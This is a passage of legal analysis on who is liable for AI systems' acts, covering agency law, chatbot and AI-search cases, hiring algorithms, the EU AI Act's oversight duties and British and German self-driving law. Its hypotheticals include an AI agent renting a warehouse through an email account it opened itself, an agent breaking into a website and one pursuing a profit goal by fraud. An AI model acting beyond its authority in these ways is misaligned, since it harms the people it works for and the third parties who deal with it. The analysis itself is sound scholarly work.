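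An organisation can also ratify an unauthorised act done on its behalf by approving it afterwards. The law then treats the act as authorised from the start. The organisation must know the important facts, and it can't ratify only the favourable parts of a bargain. Keeping and using goods that an employee had no authority to order can count as ratification.

Actual and apparent authority don't depend on whether anyone was watching the agent, but ratification can depend on it. Suppose an AI agent orders printer toner that nobody wanted. If a manager with power to approve the order sees it, says nothing and starts using the toner, the supplier has a good argument that the company ratified the purchase. The argument is much weaker if nobody noticed the order.

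### Why a computer program is not a legal agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* defines agency as a relationship in which the principal and the agent both consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under its control. Software can't consent in the legal sense or owe anyone loyalty. Actual authority also depends on what the agent "reasonably believes", which is hard to say for a program. Comment e to section 1.04 therefore concludes that a program cannot be an agent or a principal, and that programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them.

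In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later. He also points out that the *Restatement* cites only one article in support and ignores earlier opposing scholarship. Some of those scholars argued that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if a business uses it like one. Others think the resulting relationship would be unrecognisable as agency. One possible compromise is to apply more of agency law as a system becomes more autonomous.

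The *Restatement* has the better argument for now, because much of agency law consists of duties the agent owes. An employee who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the customer she misled, and her employer may also have a claim against her. Neither remedy works against a program. Classing software as an instrument doesn't release the organisation, since people are generally responsible for what they say and sign with their own instruments.

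Contract law has long accepted that a contract can exist whether or not a human was in the loop. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from a machine at an unattended car park, and the Court of Appeal readily found a contract between him and the owner. Almost every American state has since adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), under which automated systems can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did.

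### An insurer and its "unimaginative" computer

*State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972) is an early example of a company trying to avoid liability by blaming its computer. Bockhorst had an accident after his car insurance had lapsed for non-payment. He then told his local State Farm agent about the accident and paid the premium. State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident, and the company later argued that this was a mistake and that it owed him nothing.

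The federal appeals court held that State Farm had to provide the cover. It said that a computer follows the information and directions people give it, and that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault". The court attributed the errors to State Farm's employees and agents, even though an "unimaginative mechanical device" had processed the policy.

The computer carried out the reinstatement, so the court did not rely on any employee having approved it. But human knowledge still mattered. Because State Farm's local agent knew about the accident, the court treated the company as knowing all the facts when it gave up its right to rely on the lapse. If Bockhorst had hidden the accident, State Farm would have had a much better case, even if the computer had made the same error.

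The court's reasoning about programmers fits a modern AI model less well, because nobody writes the model's individual answers and its developer often can't predict them. But a company that uses such a model to deal with customers has chosen to communicate through it, and that choice is enough to justify holding the company to most of the model's answers.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

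The law sometimes lets a party out of a contract it entered by serious mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore retailer accidentally advertised a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 printers, and the website accepted the orders automatically. The Court of Appeal held the contracts void because the buyers knew that the price was a mistake.

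*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) raised the same issue, but with no human buyer or seller involved in the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with software written largely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its supply of market prices. The exchange then treated some customers' borrowed positions as too risky and automatically sold their bitcoin to buy ether, another cryptocurrency. Few normal offers were available, so the exchange accepted the fallback price in B2C2's program, which was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

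Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, since Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine replied that the contracts were void for mistake. The programs couldn't know anything, so the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what Boonen had known when he wrote the software. It considered whether he had expected that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. It found that he had done neither, and B2C2 won by a majority.

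Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked how a reasonable trader would have reacted to seeing the trades as they happened. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach produces a more sensible price, but it requires the court to imagine a supervisor who wasn't there. It would also reduce the certainty that traders want from an exchange whose rules make trades final.

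Nobody was in the loop for these trades, and nobody on the loop at either company stopped them. The lack of human involvement may have helped B2C2. The majority was willing to consider anything the programmer learned up to the moment of the contract, so B2C2 could have lost its profit if a trader had watched the price appear and understood the mistake. Such a rule gives a company some reason not to monitor its trades, although a court could treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

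The majority's approach also depends on the software doing what its programmer planned. The trial judge had compared the programs to a kitchen blender, a machine with no mind of its own, and left open how to treat a computer that might be said to have one. If two language models negotiate a price, what their developers knew months earlier may reveal very little about the deal.

### Air Canada's chatbot

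In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument remarkable, and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another.

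No employee approved the chatbot's answer, and nothing suggests that one was watching the conversation. The tribunal didn't need to know whether one was, because Moffatt had dealt with Air Canada and Air Canada had supplied the answer. But his claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal also had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It found that the airline had not. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence to that claim, though a passenger could then argue that the answer was a term of his contract.

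Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, sees the case as a possible precedent for a corporate duty of care over chatbots. It is a weak formal precedent because small-claims decisions don't bind courts. The result is still persuasive, because a company that saves money by replacing its call centre with a chatbot should be bound by the chatbot's promises as it would have been by the call centre's.

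### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Unlike Moffatt, a customer who relied on what a chatbot told him, the claimants in a group of German cases had no dealings with the system. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a regional court in Munich considered an AI Overview, one of the summaries that Google displays above its search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the overview that appeared when someone searched for one of their names with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested.

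The overview began with "Yes", connected the publishers with subscription traps and dubious business practices, and advised readers on what to do. The system had confused the publishers with other businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that had nothing to do with the publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German law requires the operator of an ordinary search engine to act only once someone has alerted it to an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole internet and people need search engines to use it. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own structure and wording and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own. Otherwise the publishers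 might have had nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the false claims.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check the links but rejected this as an excuse. German courts already hold newspapers liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. This is convincing, particularly for a feature that appeals to people mainly because it saves them from opening the pages.

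The court granted an interim injunction against most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law allows such an order without proof of fault, so the publishers didn't have to show that anyone at Google had been careless. They would normally need to prove fault to obtain damages.

Nobody at Google had to approve the overview, and no team could approve every overview. Schneier puts Google's traffic at more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 160,000 a second. The lack of human approval made no difference to whose statement the overview was. But the court considered whether Google could have prevented the harm. It said Google could have compared the overview with its sources, using automated checks if necessary, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. The court did not decide whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint.

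Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that the duty to verify after a complaint could matter more to search engines than attribution does, because the court didn't limit that duty to obvious violations. Google told The Decoder that overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). As of 15 June, the company was set to appeal, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

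### A second ruling against Google, and one in its favour

A court in Aachen adopted the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case, which concerned a detailed answer about a doctor in Google's AI Mode, a search feature that writes longer replies. The answer said that his hospital had suspended him and that he had a criminal conviction. The suspension and conviction were in fact those of another former professor. The doctor complained to Google on the day he found out, and his lawyer sent a formal warning about two weeks later. Google declined to act. The court observed that Google could have learned that the answer was false by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI.

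The Berlin court reached a different result in LG Berlin II (2026), four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company claimed that Google was using its trade marks in AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands, with links to the sellers. EU law requires the defendant to have used the mark in its own commercial communication and to have had direct or indirect control over that use. The court found neither, because users would recognise the text as a summary of search results and Google did not steer its content, which depended on what others had published.

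SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the Munich and Berlin rulings need not conflict, because the perfume answers in the Berlin case stayed close to their sources while the Munich overview contained an invented connection. Grünecker sees markedly different views of the search engine's role in the two rulings. Both readings have merit. The legal tests differ, and a company can be responsible for a false statement about a publisher without using a perfume maker's trade mark. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice.

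But the courts did describe Google's control differently. The Munich court emphasised that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court stressed that Google didn't determine the content of a particular answer. Both descriptions are true, just as a finance director can set the rules for thousands of payments without choosing any one of them. For false statements, the Munich court's focus on the algorithms makes more sense. If a company were responsible only for answers it individually controlled, it could avoid responsibility by automating more.

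### When the software company is the agent

*Mobley v. Workday* also involves AI and an "agent", but the alleged agent is a company. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform. Every application failed, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination.

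American discrimination statutes generally cover employers and their agents. Workday is a legal person that can agree to act for someone, so the *Restatement*'s objection to treating programs as agents doesn't apply. Mobley wants to hold the alleged agent itself responsible for work that employers gave it, whereas agency law is ordinarily used to hold the principal responsible, as State Farm was for what its computer did.

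In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let that theory proceed. The law firm Seyfarth quotes her finding that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers "delegated their traditional function of rejecting candidates" to Workday. She rejected Workday's argument that it merely supplied a tool for applying employers' criteria, because the software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. She did not accept Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an "employment agency".

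The human role matters more here than in the chatbot cases. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's AI made. If recruiters had read every file and used the software only for sorting, it would be harder to argue that employers had delegated the decision. A software company might therefore require a recruiter to click "confirm" before each rejection. That should help the company only if the recruiter makes the decision, because confirming rejections without reading the files still leaves the choice to the software.

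Judge Lin has not ruled on whether Workday discriminated or was in fact the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claims proceed provisionally as a collective action, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin dismissed part of the latest complaint but kept the claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that she kept them because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California.

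### Kolt on controlling an agent that is a machine

Organisations usually control human agents by rewarding good work, watching what they do and punishing misconduct. Kolt uses agency law and economics to explain why these methods may fail with AI agents, without claiming that AI agents are legal agents.

He starts with problems that human and AI agents share. An agent often knows things its principal doesn't, has discretion over how to carry out instructions, may not act in the principal's interests and may pass the work to someone else. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use and when it should ask for permission, though most human employees would assume that fraud was not allowed.

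The usual remedies are weaker when the agent is a machine:

- A sales commission works because the salesperson wants money. Kolt doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent pursues its goal.
- Monitoring may fail because the agent works too fast and on too large a scale, or takes steps that a human observer finds hard to interpret.
- Fines and damage to a reputation deter people, but it is unclear how anyone could impose them on software.

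The point about incentives is strongest for a deployer that can't retrain the system. A developer can reward behaviour during training, though that doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave later. Nobody can personally monitor every action of an agent that takes hundreds a minute, but a company can log them all and block some automatically, which it could never do with a travelling salesman.

Kolt proposes making agents' activities more visible and dividing liability among those who design, operate and use them. Attributing an agent's acts to the company that uses it helps with part of this. A penalty can persuade the company to limit what the software may do, even though it can't deter the software itself. Penalties will work best on companies that can change the system or refuse to use it, and less well on a small shop with no choice of supplier and no access to the logs.

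### What attribution leaves unsettled

For ordinary promises and public statements, if an organisation must treat its software's words as its own, the label given to human supervision of that software is largely irrelevant to outsiders. Moffatt had no way of knowing whether someone at Air Canada was reading the chat, and his refund shouldn't have depended on it.

The claim becomes weaker when the software does something nobody authorised or expected. Kolt quotes the law professor Simon Chesterman, who argues that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes most autonomous, because a principal isn't bound by acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Taken literally, his proposal could give companies a defence that they don't have when software is merely their instrument. Suppose a company uses an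 AI agent to pay invoices:

| What the AI agent does | If courts treat it as an instrument | If courts treat it like a human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a genuine invoice | The company's act | The company's act, by actual authority |
| Promises a regular supplier early payment through the company's usual account | Probably the company's promise | Probably the company's promise, by apparent authority |
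| Rents a warehouse from a stranger, using an email account it opened itself | Open to argument | Not the company's act unless it ratifies the deal |

The warehouse owner in the bottom row is in a difficult position because he can't sue the software, and the company did nothing to make him trust it. He could have sued a human employee who pretended to have authority. A court that treated the agent as an instrument might still hold the company to the deal because it released the software into the market. The owner could have protected himself by contacting the company before handing over the keys.

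Outsiders can't always rely on an appearance of authority either. In 2023 a man got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. No court ruled on the deal, but he would have struggled to prove that he reasonably believed the dealer meant to sell at that price.

Individuals who use AI agents may need more protection than companies. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson opposes applying principal-agent liability to end users and would hold them liable for intentional or reckless acts but not for negligence. He imagines an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes an AI system's false and defamatory story. The blogger deserves sympathy, but the person defamed suffers the same damage as if the blogger had known, and did even less to cause it. Protecting users from negligence claims would be easier to defend if the developer had to pay instead.

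Attribution also helps claimants less when software causes physical harm. The law judges a promise largely by how it appears to the person who receives it, so a court can hold a company to the words without examining how the software produced them. However, it usually judges an injury by whether someone took reasonable care. A court would readily treat the dosing software's order as the hospital's own, but the baby's family would still have to prove that someone was careless or rely on the hospital's non-delegable duty.

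## Statutes that assign duties by supervisory role

In negligence, vicarious liability and agency cases, a court decides after the injury what each party should have done. A legislature can settle part of this in advance, either by listing what an overseer must be able to do or by naming who must pay regardless of what the overseer did. The EU, Britain, Germany and California have passed such laws. These laws define the roles in their own terms and largely avoid the labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command".

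Under some of the laws, the legal result depends on whether the overseer can do the job, and under others only on whether somebody holds it. If the hospital's pharmacist left and her title went to a colleague who can't interpret the screen, the result could change only under the first kind of law.

### Five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts with the developer. Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as it stood in July 2026, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, and many medical devices that contain AI. The developer must also enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

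| What the overseer must be able to do | What the hospital's pharmacist might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning that the software sometimes misplaces decimal points, and a screen that highlights unusual doses |
| Remain aware that she may rely on it too much | Training on automation bias |
| Interpret its output correctly | The dose per kilogram, shown beside the baby's weight |
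| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to cancel or change the dose |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A stop button that doesn't leave the patient in danger |

The five items cover the information, judgement and controls an overseer needs, but not the time needed to act. A car like Uber's in Tempe would satisfy the last item because the operator could take the wheel at any time, even though its alert came a fifth of a second before impact. A regulator could still rely on the general duty to make oversight *effective*, since oversight that comes too late to prevent harm isn't effective. But a developer who treats the five items as a checklist could overlook timing.

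The item on automation bias is also weak, because it covers only awareness of the bias, and awareness doesn't remove it. Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had training in using AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer would catch 80% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. But both may be looking at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistakes, which would let more through. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The exception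 therefore removes the second reviewer where a false match may do the most harm, since it can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The July 2026 amendments left that sentence unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

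The hospital would breach this rule if it gave the job to the colleague who can't interpret the screen. It's less clear whether it would breach the rule by giving a pharmacist thirty pumps to watch. She has the competence, training and authority, but little chance of noticing one wrong dose. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. The hospital could reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so the developer could settle the argument by stating there that one person may watch no more than ten pumps.

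Companies may treat the duty as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who holds a job but not whether that person is qualified to do it. If inspectors accept charts as proof, they will check only that someone was appointed, even though Article 26 also requires that person to be competent.

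Other duties in Article 26 depend on what the organisation learns while the system is running:

- The deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
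- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

Under the duty to suspend, a hospital that learns of a repeated decimal-point error can't wait for a scheduled meeting to stop using the software. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is less helpful to an injured person. If a family takes a year to find a lawyer, the hospital may already have deleted the records showing what the pharmacist saw, though the family could argue that six months was too short for medical software.

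### Fines instead of compensation

Articles 14 and 26 impose regulatory duties, and neither gives the baby's family a right to compensation. The Act also places these duties on organisations, so the pharmacist has no duties under Article 26. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires member states to enforce the Act through penalties and other measures, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined, but none of the money goes to the person harmed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the deployer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

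A breach can still help a claimant indirectly, because a court deciding a negligence claim may treat Article 26 as evidence of what a careful hospital does. German law goes further and makes a person who culpably breaches a statute intended to protect others liable for the damage. Case law has not yet settled whether Article 26 is such a statute. Even if it is, the family would have to prove that the breach led to the bleed, and a qualified pharmacist might have missed the same error.

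The Omnibus also postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems put on the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital in the EU that installs dosing software in July 2028 could therefore run it unchanged without ever having to meet the duties in Article 26. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

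The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, which is easier to satisfy, for example with a slide presentation. Article 26 still requires trained overseers, so the change matters most for people who use AI systems outside the high-risk categories.

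### SCHUFA and the person who signs the refusal

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign each decision, but under EU data protection law a human's involvement can be too slight to count.

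*SCHUFA Holding* (2023) concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it had only produced information and that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

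The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its reasoning, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. This reason is persuasive and resembles a test of who had the power to prevent harm, because SCHUFA could correct a faulty score, whereas a clerk at the bank could only see that it was low.

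The "draws strongly" standard measures how closely the outcome follows the score, which may reveal little about the human's role. Suppose two banks each receive 100 low scores and refuse 95 of the loans. At one bank, an employee reads every file and usually agrees with the score. At the other, an employee approves five friends of the manager and rejects the rest without reading their files. To tell these cases apart, a court would need evidence about how the employees worked, including how long they spent on each file and what information they had besides the score.

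Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. The organisation is exempt from liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. The claimant must show actual damage, and a refused borrower may struggle to prove that she would have received the loan after a proper review.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

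Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as reliability or health. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

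This test depends more on what the overseer can do than the one in *SCHUFA* does. A bank employee who reads the file, has information beyond the score and can approve the loan is meaningfully involved even if she agrees with the score 95 times out of 100. She isn't meaningfully involved, whatever her job title, if she has only a few seconds and no authority to depart from the score. Organisations will have room to argue about cases between these two until ministers or courts fill in the details. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but don't have to follow it.

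The consequences of failing the test are also milder than under the old British rule. Organisations can now take most significant decisions by automated means, although restrictions remain for sensitive information such as health data. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A company therefore has less reason to pretend that a human took the decision, but it still has some, because a nominal reviewer who passed as meaningful would free it from providing these safeguards.

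### The manufacturer's continuing control

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, does create a right to compensation. Its most useful idea for AI is "manufacturer's control". Under the 1985 Directive, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. The new Directive accounts for the fact that a software company can keep changing its product for years after the sale. A manufacturer retains control if it supplies updates or is able to, or if it authorises someone else's changes.

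Suppose the dosing software works properly when the hospital buys it, and an update introduces the decimal-point error six months later. The developer can't avoid liability by showing that the software worked when sold, because the update was within its control. The same applies if the error appears after a change in the hospital's records system and the developer fails to supply an update needed to keep the software safe. If the developer supplied the update and the hospital didn't install it, the recitals treat the missing update as outside the developer's control. Liability therefore follows the power to prevent harm fairly closely, since a developer that can repair every copy isn't excused merely because the fault appeared late.

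Under the Directive, the developer also remains fully liable to the baby even if an act or omission by someone else, such as the pharmacist, contributed to the injury, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. By contrast, in *Benavides* the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, and Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was reduced by that percentage.

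The AI Act may also matter in these claims, because a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it didn't comply with a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, the family could argue that a screen showing only millilitres and a patient number didn't allow effective oversight. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, and the family would still have to prove causation or persuade the court to presume it. Article 14 could still help the family more as evidence of a defect than as a duty enforced by fines.

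The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It wouldn't compensate a woman who was unfairly denied a loan because of a credit score, or a company whose payments agent sent money to a fraudster.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped some of those claimants. They would still have had to prove fault, for example that a deployer failed to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions, or that a developer hadn't designed the system for effective human oversight. Courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw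 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal also made coverage depend on human review. According to its recitals, it didn't need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI system had only given advice, because tracing the damage to a human act was then no harder than in a case without AI. That is true of the last step, but knowing who acted last doesn't establish whether a careful person would have rejected the advice or why the system gave it. A hospital could have avoided the proposal's rules by having a pharmacist approve every dose. Claimants lost a useful presumption when the proposal was withdrawn, but the withdrawal also removed a rule that would have given defendants a considerable legal advantage for adding a nominal human reviewer.

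### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle meets the "self-driving test" only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car fails the test if it needs a human on the loop, meaning someone who must watch the road and be ready to take the wheel, as Vasquez had to in Tempe. The person supervising such a car is an ordinary driver.

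An authorised car may still need a "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but isn't controlling it. The UK Act gives that person immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the car runs a red light while she reads a newspaper, she commits no offence. The immunity doesn't cover offences unrelated to the way the car is driven, such as having no licence. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking once she has chosen to leave the car. She loses the immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself somewhere outside its authorised limits.

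The most important exception involves a "transition demand", in which the car signals the user to take control by the end of a set period. If that period is ten seconds and the car hits a cyclist after six, the user is immune even if she hasn't looked up, but after twelve she can normally be prosecuted as a driver would be. She remains immune, however, if the collision happens because the car didn't deal safely with her failure to respond, as its authorisation required. She is also immune if control passes to her just before an unavoidable offence, unless her own driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

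The Act's conditions make this handover fairer than those at Tempe and Key Largo. Ministers must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that any user, including users with disabilities, can perceive the demand, and that the period is long enough to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely during that period and give another alert at the end. These rules address the time an overseer needs, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't mention. Ministers haven't yet decided how long is enough. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* notes that the government's suggestions include a minimum interval. An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds would be a poor basis for that minimum, since some drivers in the experiments needed more than twenty seconds.

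In criminal proceedings, the user has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. She will usually need data from the car, so the company holding that data has considerable influence over her defence.

Compensation comes from a different statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under that Act, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays people injured in an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself. They don't have to prove that the user was inattentive or the software was defective. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

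### The licensed operator and the timetable

Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and their passengers will not be responsible for the driving. A licensed operator must oversee these journeys and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The operator must be of good repute, in good financial standing and capable of carrying out its duties competently. A separate "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that one company may hold both roles, and that penalties for failing in these roles include fines and the loss of an authorisation or licence.

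Organisations hold both roles. Giving the duties to a company makes it harder to blame everything on an employee in a control room, but the licensing rules will still have to prevent the company from giving that employee too many cars to watch, such as fifty.

None of this protects a British driver yet, because ministers can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Lightwood (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the statement in 2027. The draft doesn't cover handing control back to a user-in-charge; the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) leaves that to later rules. The UK government's *Next step on the UK rollout of self-driving vehicles* (2025), published in December, gave the second half of 2027 as the date for the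 full regulations, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* repeats that date.

One part of the Act took effect on 15 May 2026, allowing companies to apply for permits to run passenger services without a driver. Uber and the British company Wayve didn't use that route when they began carrying paying passengers in London in September. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that their cars have private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, remain ready to intervene and stay legally responsible for the journey. That driver has to monitor the car, a task people do badly, without the immunity that the Act will give to a user-in-charge.

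### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres from outside. The supervisor has four main duties:

- If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, assess the alternative manoeuvre it proposes and approve it if the available data show that it is safe. The vehicle might propose crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry.
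- Deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- Evaluate signals about the vehicle's condition and take any safety measures they call for.
- Contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle puts itself into a "minimal-risk" state, for example by stopping at the roadside with its hazard lights on.

The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road continuously, because these duties mostly begin with a signal from the vehicle. The law requires the vehicle to signal in good time when it needs to be deactivated, and implementing rules set qualifications for supervisors. This role is better designed than Vasquez's, because the supervisor makes particular decisions when prompted instead of watching for rare events. Its main weakness is that it depends on the vehicle detecting its own problems. If the software misclassifies a pedestrian and gives no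 signal, the supervisor will usually have breached no duty.

The pedestrian can still recover from the vehicle's keeper, who is usually its owner. German law makes the keeper strictly liable for injury and property damage from the operation of a vehicle, except in cases of force majeure. It caps liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million when an autonomous driving function was in use, twice the usual amount. The keeper must also ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties and carry insurance that covers the supervisor. A victim may sue the supervisor for negligence but rarely needs to. The list of duties therefore mainly affects safety, regulation and who ultimately pays, not whether the victim is compensated.

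### California and the draft SAFE AI Act

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't define a supervisor. If the dosing hospital were in California, neither it nor the developer could defeat the family's claim by saying that the software had chosen the dose by itself.

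The law removes an excuse but does not create a new ground of liability. The family must still prove negligence, a defect or another basis for the claim. A defendant may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the developer can still argue that the pharmacist should have caught the error.

The difficult cases will involve foreseeability. A developer whose agent finds a new way to break into a website might argue that nobody could have predicted it, which sounds much like a claim that the agent acted autonomously. The sensible distinction is between what the system did and what the developer could have known. Evidence that careful testing would not have revealed the danger is relevant to negligence, but the fact that no human chose the particular step is not, because that is true of nearly everything an agent does.

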